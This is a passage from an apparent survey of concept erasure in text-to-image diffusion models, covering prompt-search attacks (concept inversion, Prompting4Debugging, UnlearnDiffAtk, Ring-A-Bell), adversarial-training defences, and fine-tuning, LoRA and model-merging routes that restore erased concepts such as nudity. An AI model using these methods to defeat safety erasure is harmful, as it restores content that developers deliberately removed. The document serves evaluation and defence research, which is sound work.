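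## Prompts that bring concepts back, and training against them

A model that no longer draws churches when a prompt says "church" may still draw them for other prompts, because many different text embeddings lead to a picture of a church. Erasure changes the model's response to the embeddings used in training and to others close by, but more distant ones can still produce a church. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that has had "car" erased but still draws jeeps, because it never learned to treat the two words alike.

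Li and colleagues measured this effect while developing AEGIS. They used ESD to erase nudity, targeting a single word, and compared the noise predictions before and after erasure for that word and four related ones. The predictions changed a lot for the target word and its closest synonym, but only a little for the other three.

RECE uses a formula to calculate embeddings that still produce the erased concept, but this only works for single attention matrices. For a whole network, researchers have to search step by step, and four of these search methods have become standard tests.

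### Four standard tests

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues introduced concept inversion, which is textual inversion applied to an erased model. It looks for an embedding v that gives the lowest noise error on pictures x of the target:

$$v^{*}=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,v)\right\rVert_2^2$$

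The tester needs the erased model's weights, some pictures of the target and a fair amount of computing power, but does not change the weights. The test produces a list of numbers that users cannot type into a prompt box, so it matters mainly for open-weight models.

Pham and colleagues tested learned embeddings on seven erasure methods and ten kinds of object. When the prompt named the erased object, a classifier recognised it in 9.9% of pictures on average. With a learned embedding, this rose to 57.9%, compared with 77.9% for the original model. After ESD had erased churches, they appeared in 0.8% of pictures when named and in 87.4% with the embedding. The results vary more than the researchers suggest when they conclude that all seven methods can be fully circumvented. With Forget-Me-Not, for example, the embedding brought back no churches, possibly because the edit had damaged the model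 too badly.

Pham and colleagues tested whether a learned embedding can supply a concept that a model lacks. They trained two small generators of handwritten digits, one of them without any examples of a particular digit. Textual inversion worked much worse for the missing digit, which supports its use as a test of erasure.

Prompting4Debugging searches for ordinary tokens instead. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, look for a prompt c* that makes the erased model θ predict the same noise as the original model θ₀ predicts for the target prompt c:

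$$\min_{c^{*}}\left\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\,|\,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t\,|\,c^{*})\right\rVert_2^2$$

This method requires the weights of both models. About half of the benchmark prompts that had seemed safe could be altered to get past many of the safeguards tested.

UnlearnDiffAtk, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, introduced, needs only the erased model and a picture x of the target. It relies on the fact that a diffusion model can act as a classifier. If e_i is the model's average noise error on the picture with prompt c_i, the probability that the picture belongs to that prompt is

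$$p(c_i\,|\,x)=\frac{\exp(-e_i)}{\sum_j\exp(-e_j)}$$

If a picture of a church gives an error of 1 with the prompt "church" and 3 with "boat", the model assigns the picture to "church" with a probability of 88%. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for the prompt with the lowest error. Concept inversion minimises the same error, but UnlearnDiffAtk may only add three to five tokens in front of an existing prompt.

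Ring-A-Bell does not use the generator at all. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, use only a text encoder f. They take N pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include the concept, and average the difference between their embeddings:

$$\hat c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(P_i^{\text{with}})-f(P_i^{\text{without}})\bigr]$$

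For Van Gogh's style, one pair might be a description of a wheat field with and without the painter's name. Ring-A-Bell adds a multiple of ĉ to the embedding of another prompt and searches for tokens whose embedding is close to the result. A tester can prepare these prompts in advance and try them on a hosted service. Hsu and colleagues report that the prompts can raise the rate of unwanted pictures by more than 30% for most removal methods. The test depends on the target model responding to text in a similar way, which may explain why it worked poorly on FLUX.

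### Training against the worst prompt

A developer can run such a search during erasure and train the model on whatever it finds. This is adversarial training, a technique that researchers first developed for image classifiers. It turns erasure into a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c^{*})\qquad\text{where}\qquad c^{*}=\arg\min_{c'}L_{\text{attack}}(\theta,c')$$

The inner search finds the prompt c* that best makes the current model generate the target again. The outer step changes the weights so that this prompt no longer works, and the search starts again on the changed model.

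Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, built AdvUnlearn on this idea. Its inner search optimises the embedding of one extra token for 30 steps, with a loss like that of Prompting4Debugging. The outer step applies ESD's loss to the result. Zhang and colleagues used UnlearnDiffAtk to test several versions that erased nudity:

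| Training | Part of the model changed | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73% | 18.2 |
| ESD with the inner search | U-Net | 43% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 65% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 4% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21% | 19.3 |

Adding the search for adversarial prompts to ESD made the model more robust but worsened its images of other subjects. AdvUnlearn therefore adds a preservation loss on 243 prompts for ordinary objects, after a language model has removed any that relate to the target. When AdvUnlearn trained the U-Net, this loss restored image quality, but the model lost most of the added robustness. Training the text encoder instead gave a much lower attack success rate with about the same FID.

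Zhang and colleagues tried training the text encoder because it has fewer weights than the U-Net and so trains faster, and because earlier research had suggested that changing it can control what the whole model draws. Developers can also reuse the trained encoder in related models. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 16% without further training. In DreamShaper, a less closely related model, the rate fell only from 90% to 61%.

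Training takes about 22 hours on an A6000, with each of the 1,000 updates taking 79 seconds. A version with a single search step takes about 3.4 hours, but attacks on it succeed 29% of the time instead of 21%.

A local user can also easily undo the erasure by replacing the text encoder with the original, which is public. This form of AdvUnlearn therefore suits hosted services better than open-weight models.

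### Receler, RACE, STEREO and S-GRACE

Other defences use the same two levels but differ in how they search and what they train. Receler leaves the U-Net's weights unchanged and inserts a small "eraser" after each cross-attention layer, which increases the total number of weights by 0.37%. Huang and colleagues alternate between training the erasers and training several extra prompt embeddings to bring the target back.

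Receler protects the rest of the picture by penalising any output from the erasers outside the area where attention to the target's words exceeds a threshold. If the target is a church, this preserves the background behind it but does not directly protect barns or castles in other pictures. That may be why Receler lost nearly half of the similar concepts in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark. A user who runs the model locally can also remove the erasers.

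RACE reduces the cost of the search. Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, found that they could bring a concept back from an ESD model by searching at just one step of the generation process. RACE therefore picks a random step for each update and looks for a small change δ to the target's embedding c that brings the concept back. It then trains the model to give ESD's usual replacement r for the changed embedding:

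$$L=\left\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t\,|\,c+\delta)-r\right\rVert_2^2,\qquad|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

The limit ε applies to every number in the embedding, so RACE only covers a small region around the original word. For nudity, RACE lowered the success rate of the strongest attack that uses the model's weights by 30 percentage points. Concept inversion has no such limit, and *SuMa* (2025) reports that RACE is still vulnerable to it.

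According to Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, STEREO first identifies the embeddings that still bring the target back, then uses them together with anchor concepts for the final erasure. *SuMa* found that STEREO withstood concept inversion but reduced image quality.

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, examined how much these cheaper searches miss. The exact attack loss is an average over all noise patterns and generation steps, and each method estimates it from samples. They compared a thorough search with 100 samples, a search like AdvUnlearn's with 10, and one like RACE's that uses the same sample throughout. They then generated pictures from the embeddings and used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched the target:

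| Search | Samples | Van Gogh | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 100 | 27.3 | 25.2 |
| Like AdvUnlearn's | 10 | 27.2 | 24.3 |
| Like RACE's | 1 | 24.8 | 24.0 |
| S-GRACE | 1 | 26.7 | 24.1 |

The paper's own method, S-GRACE, also uses one sample but adds a term that keeps the embedding's meaning close to the target's, as measured by the original text encoder. Adding this term recovered about three-quarters of the lost score for Van Gogh but only a tenth for churches.

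In its outer step, S-GRACE trains the text encoder without running the U-Net. One loss term moves the encoder's output for each embedding away from the target, and another keeps it near that embedding's original meaning, so the result should be a similar but harmless concept. A third term preserves how the encoder handles related prompts written by a language model. Erasing a concept takes four minutes, but because the change is in the text encoder, a local user can undo it as easily as AdvUnlearn's.

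### AEGIS: moving away from a better point

ESD trains the model to move away from the original model's prediction for one word, such as "church". Li and colleagues suspect that such a word often lies some distance from the centre of its group of related words, so moving away from it leaves part of the group untouched. AEGIS therefore searches for an embedding c′ that should lie nearer the centre and uses it instead of the word in ESD's formula.

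The search chooses c′ so that the original model's prediction for it is close to two others: the original model's and the current model's predictions for the target word. Li and colleagues call c′ an adversarial erasure target and added it to two existing methods for erasing nudity:

| Method | Nudity with the prompts as written | Nudity after UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20% | 76% |
| AdvUnlearn, on the U-Net | 15% | 65% |
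| ESD with the adversarial target | 6% | 26% |
| AdvUnlearn with the adversarial target | 1% | 6% |

The AdvUnlearn paper reports an attack success rate of 21%, while Li and colleagues report 65% for the same method. The rates differ because AdvUnlearn normally trains the text encoder, but Li and colleagues applied every method to the U-Net to make the comparison fair. When AdvUnlearn is applied to the U-Net, both papers report 64.79%.

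The choice affects the ranking. Attacks on the complete AEGIS method succeed 8% of the time for nudity, 12% for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches. AdvUnlearn's rates with the text encoder are 21%, 2% and 6%, so AEGIS is better for nudity but worse for Van Gogh. The U-Net comparison is still more useful for open-weight models, because a local user can't undo changes to the U-Net by restoring the public text encoder.

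AEGIS needs no pictures or prompts for preservation. It penalises the distance between the new and the original weights, but only when this conflicts with erasure. If g_e and g_r are the gradients of the erasing loss and the penalty, a conflict means that their product ⟨g_e, g_r⟩ is negative. AEGIS then follows the combined gradient

$$\hat g=g_e+\lambda g_r,\qquad\lambda=-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}$$

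If g_e is (2, 0), g_r is (−1, 1) and ω is 1, then λ is 1 and the combined gradient is (1, 1). This is at right angles to g_r, so a small step along it still erases without increasing the penalty. ω starts at zero and rises during training, so erasure has priority early on.

The results were weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with attack success rates of 27% for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh and 16% for churches. Li and colleagues attribute this to the newer model's different text encoder and training data.

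### The same prompt with different noise

An erased concept can also return without any attack. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, September 2026) retested prompts that had produced no forbidden content in a benchmark, which uses one fixed starting noise per prompt. Changing only the noise brought the concept back in up to 55% of pictures, depending on the erasure method. An ordinary user also changes the noise by asking for another version of a picture.

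Testing each prompt with one starting noise isn't enough. If 5% of starting noises bring a concept back for a particular prompt, a tester needs 59 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the problem to the way erasure methods choose noise during training. Only some starting noises produce the target, so random sampling uses many of erasure's few updates on pictures with little to erase. Their remedy, adaptive noise sampling, generates pictures from a batch of starting noises and uses a classifier to estimate the probability A that each picture shows the target. It then multiplies each picture's erasing loss by A divided by the batch average of A. If four pictures have probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the weights are 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0.

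With four existing methods, this reduced the return of nudity under new noise by 67% on average and lowered the success rates of prompt attacks. For some methods, it erased the target slightly less well but preserved other concepts much better. The developer needs a reliable classifier for the target, and training takes longer because the model has to finish each picture before the classifier can be applied.

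### Training for an audit

Deng and colleagues argued in October 2026 that prompt attacks test only the route from text to picture. They used an audit that skips this route by giving the erased model a partly noisy latent that still contains information about the target, then measuring whether the model can complete the picture. For several erasure methods, models that resisted prompt attacks after golf balls were erased could still reconstruct them.

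They say this is because most robust methods mainly change the text encoder or cross-attention, whose key and value matrices contain only 2.2% of the U-Net's weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

AVCE edits both the cross-attention layers and the self-attention layers, through which parts of the picture influence one another. It runs several searches for embeddings that act like the target but lie far from its name, and combines them into a single point in the most vulnerable direction. It uses one formula to edit cross-attention at that point and another to weaken the target's visual pattern in self-attention. It then fine-tunes the two sets of layers in turn, with losses that measure the remaining traces of the target in each.

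Deng and colleagues report that, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX, AVCE has attack success rates 4.9 times lower than the strongest competing method's and audit scores 3.8 times better. The audit result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they designed AVCE around the kind of audit they use to judge it. The latent itself may also supply much of the picture, as with inverted images.

### Tests devised by language models

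The standard attacks follow a fixed procedure. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) introduced STACE, which has language-model agents devise new tests. One agent uses a library of summarised research papers to propose a way to make the model draw an erased concept, such as Mickey Mouse. Another criticises the proposal for lack of novelty, feasibility or detail. After several rounds, a third agent writes and runs the code, and a detector checks the pictures. The agents use a summary of the results to plan the next test.

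STACE found 4.3% more failures than the best of five other evaluation methods based on language models. This small advantage does not show that STACE finds more than a search that uses the model's weights. One of STACE's measures counts a test as successful if any picture in it shows the target. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of pictures, a test with ten pictures has a 40% chance of counting as a success even when the target never appears. For a developer, STACE's main advantage is probably its readable reports, which describe the kind of request that failed.

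### Whether resistance carries over to new attacks

AdvUnlearn offers some evidence that it does. Zhang and colleagues trained it against one search and tested the text-encoder version with four others. PEZ and PH2P, like UnlearnDiffAtk, look for prompts made of ordinary tokens:

| Attack | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| PH2P | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6% |
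| UnlearnDiffAtk | 2% | 6% | 14% | 8% |
| Concept inversion | 28% | 36% | 48% | 44% |

The defence worked well against token searches but much less well against concept inversion, which can use any embedding. Zhang and colleagues find this unsurprising, because textual inversion can represent objects that a model has never seen. But the experiment with handwritten digits suggests that textual inversion represents unseen objects much less well, so part of the concept has probably survived.

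Every typed prompt has an embedding, so a model that resisted all possible embeddings would also resist all typed prompts, but no search can check every embedding. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because the search may have got stuck. Chin and colleagues found that some safeguards that act during generation interfered with the search itself. Prompts found with these safeguards switched off still worked when the safeguards were switched back on.

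Low success rates for known attacks are useful for comparing defences, but a new attack could succeed more often. A developer can get better evidence by testing on at least one very different attack that was kept out of training, adapting attacks to the defence being tested, and repeating each prompt with many starting noises. These tests don't cover attackers who retrain the model's weights.

### What robustness costs

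The usual quality measures suggest that robustness can be cheap. The table shows results for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. AdvUnlearn's come from its own paper and the rest from Li and colleagues:

| Method | Success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16.7 | 0.311 |
| Receler | 65% | 17.3 | 0.297 |
| AdvUnlearn, text encoder | 21% | 19.3 | 0.290 |
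| STEREO | 14% | 18.3 | 0.286 |
| SalUn | 11% | 33.6 | 0.287 |
| AEGIS | 8% | 17.4 | 0.303 |

Only SalUn has a much worse FID than the original model. But in the CARE test, STEREO had almost lost the ability to draw a recognisable person, and AdvUnlearn had lost much of it. This is probably because the inner search keeps finding embeddings further from the target's name, some of which also describe harmless things in the same pictures. AEGIS has the best combination of scores in the table, but a developer should test it on people, similar concepts and prompts with several objects before using it.

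How much of this damage to accept depends on who controls the model. A company that hosts the model has other checks, so it can choose an erasure method that preserves more. A developer who releases the weights has more reason to accept the damage.

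## Retraining that brings concepts back

Prompt attacks don't change the model's weights, but many people who download a model train it further on their own pictures. This can bring an erased concept back, by accident or on purpose. A company may adapt the model to its products and find that it draws nudity again, although none of the new pictures showed any. Someone else may deliberately train the model on pictures of the erased concept, but the accidental case is the better test of an erasure method.

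### Concepts that return unasked

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the erased models on other pictures of the same general kind. In one test they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities. In another they erased cars, ships and birds. The table shows how often five of the models drew what they were supposed to have lost (EraseDiff, like ESD and SalUn, works by fine-tuning):

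| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 19% | 99% |
| SalUn | 36% | 94% | 83% | 91% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 5% | 3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 3% |

The new pictures were somewhat related to the erased concepts. Portraits of other celebrities train the model to turn a famous name into a particular face, which is close to what the erasure had suppressed. Still, a company could easily fine-tune on such pictures without expecting erased celebrities to return. Ten celebrities erased with MACE began to reappear after only 20 training steps on a set of 250 pictures.

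UCE held up best, and adding a LoRA to its model brought back none of the erased concepts. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest this is because UCE maps the target directly to an anchor such as "a person", while MACE's formula changes only the surrounding words and leaves the rest to fine-tuning. Damage to the model could be another reason, since UCE ruined most portraits of other people in one earlier test with 100 celebrities.

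An erased object can also appear when the prompt doesn't ask for it. After fine-tuning, some models drew a car, an erased object, when the prompt asked for an airplane. This happened with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD in at least one test. A developer who checks only prompts for the erased objects could miss it.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, took more care to keep the erased concept out of the new training pictures. After erasing golf balls, they fine-tuned the models on ten other subjects in turn, including golf clubs, tennis balls and piano keyboards, with 50 generated pictures of each. They used a classifier to remove any picture that contained a golf ball. The share of golf-ball prompts that produced a golf ball still rose from 0% to 54% for ESD, from 0% to 46% for SalUn, from 0% to 15% for MACE and from 1% to 11% for UCE. Receler, which trains against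 adversarial prompts, reached only 4%.

Receler did much worse on nudity, where its rate rose from 0% to 61%, and UCE's rate for Van Gogh's style rose from 31% to 53%. A method's stability on one concept is therefore weak evidence of its stability on another. George and colleagues used only 20 prompts per concept, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

Users often retrain a model to draw something personal, such as their own dog. In *Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026), Li and colleagues tested the effect of this by using DreamBooth and four pictures of a dog to retrain models from which guns had been erased. The model erased with ESD drew guns for 2% of plain prompts before the retraining and 24% afterwards. When they used a LoRA instead, the rate rose only to 6%, but an automated search for prompts that produce guns went from succeeding 20% of the time to 60%, so a test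 with plain prompts alone would have missed most of the change.

### Why unrelated training can undo an erasure

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified generator that consists of a single matrix. If fine-tuning moves the matrix's weights in directions that overlap with those the erasure suppressed, part of each update moves them back towards the concept. Suppose the erased direction is (1, 0) and training on dogs moves the weights along (0.2, 0.98). Every step of length 1 then moves them 0.2 towards the concept.

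They derive a lower limit on how far the weights W move back within the erased directions C:

$$\lVert P_C\,\Delta W\rVert\ge\frac{2\sqrt{(1-a)\,\gamma}}{a\lambda+(1-a)}$$

Here γ is the smallest squared overlap between the two sets of directions (0.04 in the example), a is the share of the picture that remains in the noisy latent, and λ measures how much the new pictures vary along the erased directions. When a is 0.9, the limit is 0.13 if λ is 1 and 0.67 if λ is 0.1. A small overlap can therefore have a large effect when the new pictures hardly vary along the erased directions, because they do little to constrain the weights in those directions.

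The formula does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that any overlap makes some return inevitable. Because γ is the smallest overlap, both γ and the limit are zero if even one direction of the fine-tuning avoids the concept completely. Real generators also have many nonlinear layers.

### Deliberate relearning

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried to restore ten kinds of object after ESD or UCE had erased them. One approach was ordinary DreamBooth training on pictures of the object. The other turned ESD around, training the erased model towards

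$$r=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde c)+\gamma\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

where c is the erased concept, such as "a photo of a church", c̃ is a broader one, such as "a photo of a building", and γ is now the strength of the push. ESD subtracts the difference in brackets, and this attack adds it. A classifier then measured how often the models drew the requested object:

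| Erasure method | Original model | Erased | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 75% | 0.5% | 77% | 47% |
| UCE | 75% | 11% | 49% | 58% |

Restoring one object took four to six minutes on a consumer graphics card. UCE was the most stable method when erased celebrities returned by accident, but it offered little protection against someone deliberately restoring an object.

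Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure only suppresses concepts, but their attacks may also add some of what they appear to recover. After retraining with DreamBooth, the UCE model drew chain saws in 98.5% of pictures, compared with 77% for the original model, so DreamBooth taught it more than UCE had removed. The notation for the reversed ESD attack suggests that it uses the original model's predictions, which would mean it copies the concept back from a model that never lost it. A comparison with a model that had never seen the objects would have helped separate relearning from new learning.

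*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* reported a test in November 2026 that used much less training. The test covered six methods of erasing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including the paper's own, CeFlune, which finds the few linear layers that respond most distinctively to a concept and retrains only those. Each erased model was then frozen, and a rank-4 LoRA was trained on pictures in Van Gogh's style that the original model had generated. Training lasted 100 steps with one picture per step, so each LoRA saw at most 100 pictures.

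After retraining, the style was still absent from 72.5% of the AdvUnlearn model's pictures. For ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune, a pruning method, the figure was 1.5% to 18.5%. For CeFlune, it fell from 99% to 6.5% after 50 steps and to zero after 100. Yet CeFlune had been the most resistant of nine methods, on average, to five attacks that leave the weights unchanged. Good results against prompt attacks therefore don't show that an erasure will survive retraining.

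AdvUnlearn's result is probably less impressive than it looks. The LoRA changed only the U-Net's attention layers and left AdvUnlearn's altered text encoder in place, but a local user can replace that encoder.

The researchers note that quick restoration may be useful when a concept no longer needs to be erased, for example if an artist later licenses their style. A developer who has kept the original model can usually go back to it, but that would lose any training done since the erasure. A small LoRA would restore the style and keep the later work. A company that runs the model on its own servers could also load the LoRA only for customers with a licence. But with open weights, one person can train the LoRA and everyone else only has to download it. A separate question is how far such fast relearning shows that the style was still stored in the model.

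### Merged models and stacked LoRAs

Users also combine models without training them, by averaging the weights of two models or loading several LoRAs at once. Researchers have tested the effect on erasure much less than they have tested fine-tuning, but simple arithmetic shows the risk. If a user mixes an erased model W_e with a related model W₀ that was never erased, the result is

$$W=(1-m)\,W_e+m\,W_0$$

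Setting m to 0.5 removes half of the erasing change. In the earlier two-number example, UCE sent the target (1, 0) to (0, 1). The averaged matrix sends it to (0.5, 0.5), which restores half of the original output. In a full network, the images may not change in proportion, so half an edit could suppress the concept almost completely or barely at all.

Loading several LoRAs adds their changes together. If each one moves the weights only slightly towards the concept, testing them separately would miss the combined effect. In the golf-ball experiment, ESD's rate was 34% after four new subjects and 54% after ten, which is indirect evidence that such effects can build up. But more subjects also meant more training, so stacked LoRAs could behave differently. A developer who offers a library of LoRAs should test common combinations as well as single files.

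### Meta-unlearning: rehearsing the attack

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, prepare the model for retraining before its release. If the erasure method is a formula such as UCE, they apply it first and then repeat the steps below. If it needs training, as ESD does, they combine its erasing updates with the third step in every round:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy briefly on pictures of the target, as an attacker would.
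2. Measure how well the copy has relearned the target and how much worse it has become at related harmless concepts.
3. Trace both results back through the simulated training and change the released model's weights so that the same attack would teach less and do more damage.

The third step minimises

$$L_{\text{meta}}=-L(\theta';\text{target})-\zeta\,\bigl[L(\theta';\text{harmless})-L(\theta;\text{harmless})\bigr]$$

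where L is the ordinary training loss, θ is the model to be released, θ′ is the fine-tuned copy and ζ sets the weight of the second part. Minimising this makes the attacked copy bad at the target and also bad at harmless things such as "skin" or "woman". Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction. It works by making the two gradients point in conflicting directions. If the gradient for nudity is (1, 0) and the one for women is (−0.5, 1), a small step that lowers the error on nudity raises the error on women by half as much.

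They tested several erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 after 300 steps of training on either nude or harmless pictures. The table gives the share of nude pictures, which was 97% for the original model:

| Erasure method | Nude training pictures | The same, with meta-unlearning | Harmless training pictures | The same, with meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 35% | 26% | 15% | 4% |
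| SDD | 54% | 49% | 18% | 8% |
| UCE | 37% | 25% | 27% | 4% |
| RECE | 23% | 13% | 8% | 6% |

Meta-unlearning is thus much better at preventing accidental returns than deliberate ones. Some of its advantage existed before any retraining, when it had already lowered ESD's rate from 6% to 0% and UCE's from 17% to 1%. It mainly slows an attacker down, roughly doubling the training needed. ESD's model reached 26% after 300 steps with meta-unlearning and after roughly 150 without it.

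The self-destruction also wears off. After one step of training on nude pictures, a meta-unlearned UCE model drew nothing human for the prompt "woman". Over the next 11 steps its pictures of women improved again, but their quality stayed fairly low.

### ResAlign and SHACE

ResAlign, a 2025 method, also simulates later fine-tuning during erasure, but without following every training step. According to Li and colleagues, it uses a Moreau envelope, a standard mathematical tool that describes the outcome of fine-tuning as the best point near the starting weights:

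$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;L_{\text{fine-tune}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

The second term penalises distance from the released weights θ, and a larger ρ allows the fine-tuning to move further. ResAlign can calculate how a small change in θ would change the endpoint of fine-tuning, θ*, and it adjusts θ so that the endpoint stays safe. It repeats this for different fine-tuning settings so that the protection does not depend on a single setting. It could still fail with a kind of fine-tuning unlike those it simulated.

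SHACE, Li and colleagues' own method, instead restricts which weights the erasure may change. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which calculate attention separately. SHACE first fine-tunes copies of the original model on subjects unrelated to the target, using DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, another personalisation method. It then measures how much each head's output changes in direction and in size:

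$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\lVert U_0^{\top}U\rVert_F^2}{r},\qquad \text{deviation}=\left|\log\frac{m}{m_0}\right|$$

U₀ and U hold the r main directions of the head's output before and after fine-tuning, and m₀ and m are the output's average sizes before and after. With one main direction, a turn of 60 degrees gives a similarity of 0.25. Doubling or halving the size gives a deviation of 0.69. SHACE ranks the heads by these measures, freezes the 30 most stable ones in cross-attention, and erases the target by training other weights with the loss from TICoE.

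Li and colleagues argue against storing an erasure in heads that later training hardly changes, although one might expect it to last there. They argue that later training keeps reusing these heads and pulls them back towards their original behaviour. They found that after fine-tuning, the stable heads of erased models were closer to the original model's than other heads were. However, the erasure may have changed the stable heads less in the first place, so this finding does not show that they moved back.

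Here are the results for guns before and after DreamBooth training on the four dog pictures:

| Method | Plain prompts, before | Plain prompts, after | Prompt search, before | Prompt search, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| SHACE, no frozen heads | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% |
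| SHACE, 30 random heads frozen | 2% | 4% | 34% | 42% |

Freezing heads clearly helps, but for plain prompts it hardly matters which ones. Choosing the stable heads made a difference only against the prompt search, and most of that difference existed before the dog training. The experiment is therefore better evidence for limiting the erasure to fewer heads than for the explanation about stability.

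SHACE also kept the rate for plain prompts at 4% after two kinds of fine-tuning that were not used to choose the heads, compared with 12% and 14% for ResAlign. None of these tests trained the model on guns. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE, like other methods that change the weights, offers no general guarantee against deliberate relearning.

### Releasing the weights

Before releasing a model with a concept erased, a developer should fine-tune copies of it in the ways users will. This should include at least a DreamBooth run and a LoRA on a few harmless pictures, plus a longer run on subjects close to the erased concept. After each run, the developer should test the copy with plain prompts and with a search for prompts that bring the concept back. If the concept appears more often after fine-tuning, repeating the same training on the original model shows how much of the increase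 comes from the training itself.

A company that builds on the model needs to repeat the tests after its own training. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the original developer or the company is responsible when a concept returns by accident, but they leave the question open. In practice, only the company can check its final model. It can also erase the concept again as the last step, though it then has to check for new damage.

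None of this stops someone who has pictures of the target from retraining the model on them, which takes a few minutes on a graphics card. Removing the concept from the original training data wouldn't stop them either, as the Pokémon experiment showed. A developer who also needs to prevent deliberate relearning has to keep the weights private and control what customers may train.

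## Whether the concept is still inside the model

A concept that returns after a few minutes of training may have been in the model all along, or the training may have taught it again. The difference matters most for open-weight models. If the concept is still stored, someone may find an easy way to reach it that no test has covered, whereas an attacker would have to supply a concept that is gone.

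### Where a concept is stored

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for the layers that hold a concept with a method called causal tracing. It has three steps:

1. Generate a picture from a prompt such as "a photo of a church" and record the activations of every layer.
2. Add noise to the prompt's embedding until the church disappears from the picture.
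3. Repeat the damaged run, but copy the recorded activations of one layer into it. If the church comes back, that layer carries information about churches.

Doing this for each layer shows which layers can restore a concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, knowledge of objects and styles was spread over much of the U-Net, but the text encoder had a single location that could restore a concept. A developer can edit that location quickly. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 had one too. The follow-up study *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found no such location in SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. It seems to exist only when a model uses one CLIP encoder alone, so FLUX, which uses CLIP and T5, probably lacks it too.

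*ConceptPrune* (2024) finds the neurons in the 16 feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net that respond most specifically to the target, and prunes them. To find them, it runs the model on prompts with and without the target, from the same starting noise, and compares how active each neuron is. The developer has to choose for each concept how many neurons to remove and how many generation steps to compare.

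There is little evidence that locating a concept in the model has made its erasure last longer. In the LoRA test with Van Gogh's style, ConceptPrune's erasure was about as easy to reverse as ESD's and UCE's. SHACE, which selects attention heads by their stability, did little better on plain prompts than random selection. Someone running the model locally can also replace an edited text encoder. Part of the difficulty may be that causal tracing finds layers that information passes through, which may not be the only layers that store it.

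### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure might work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the model steers away from the target when a prompt names it but can still draw it. In "destruction-based removal", the model becomes unlikely to produce the target whatever the input, and draws something similar instead.

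To find out which of these had happened, they erased ten objects and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods and tried to bring them back in several ways:

- Learned embeddings: textual inversion on 100 pictures of the target. They also ran UnlearnDiffAtk, the automated prompt search.
- Masked pictures: the model fills in a white square that covers the middle fifth of a picture of the target.
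- Half-made pictures: the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 generation steps, and the erased model finishes the picture.
- Added noise: the program adds extra noise after every step, so that generation can wander off its usual path. It tries 24 settings per prompt and keeps the picture that CLIP finds closest to the target.

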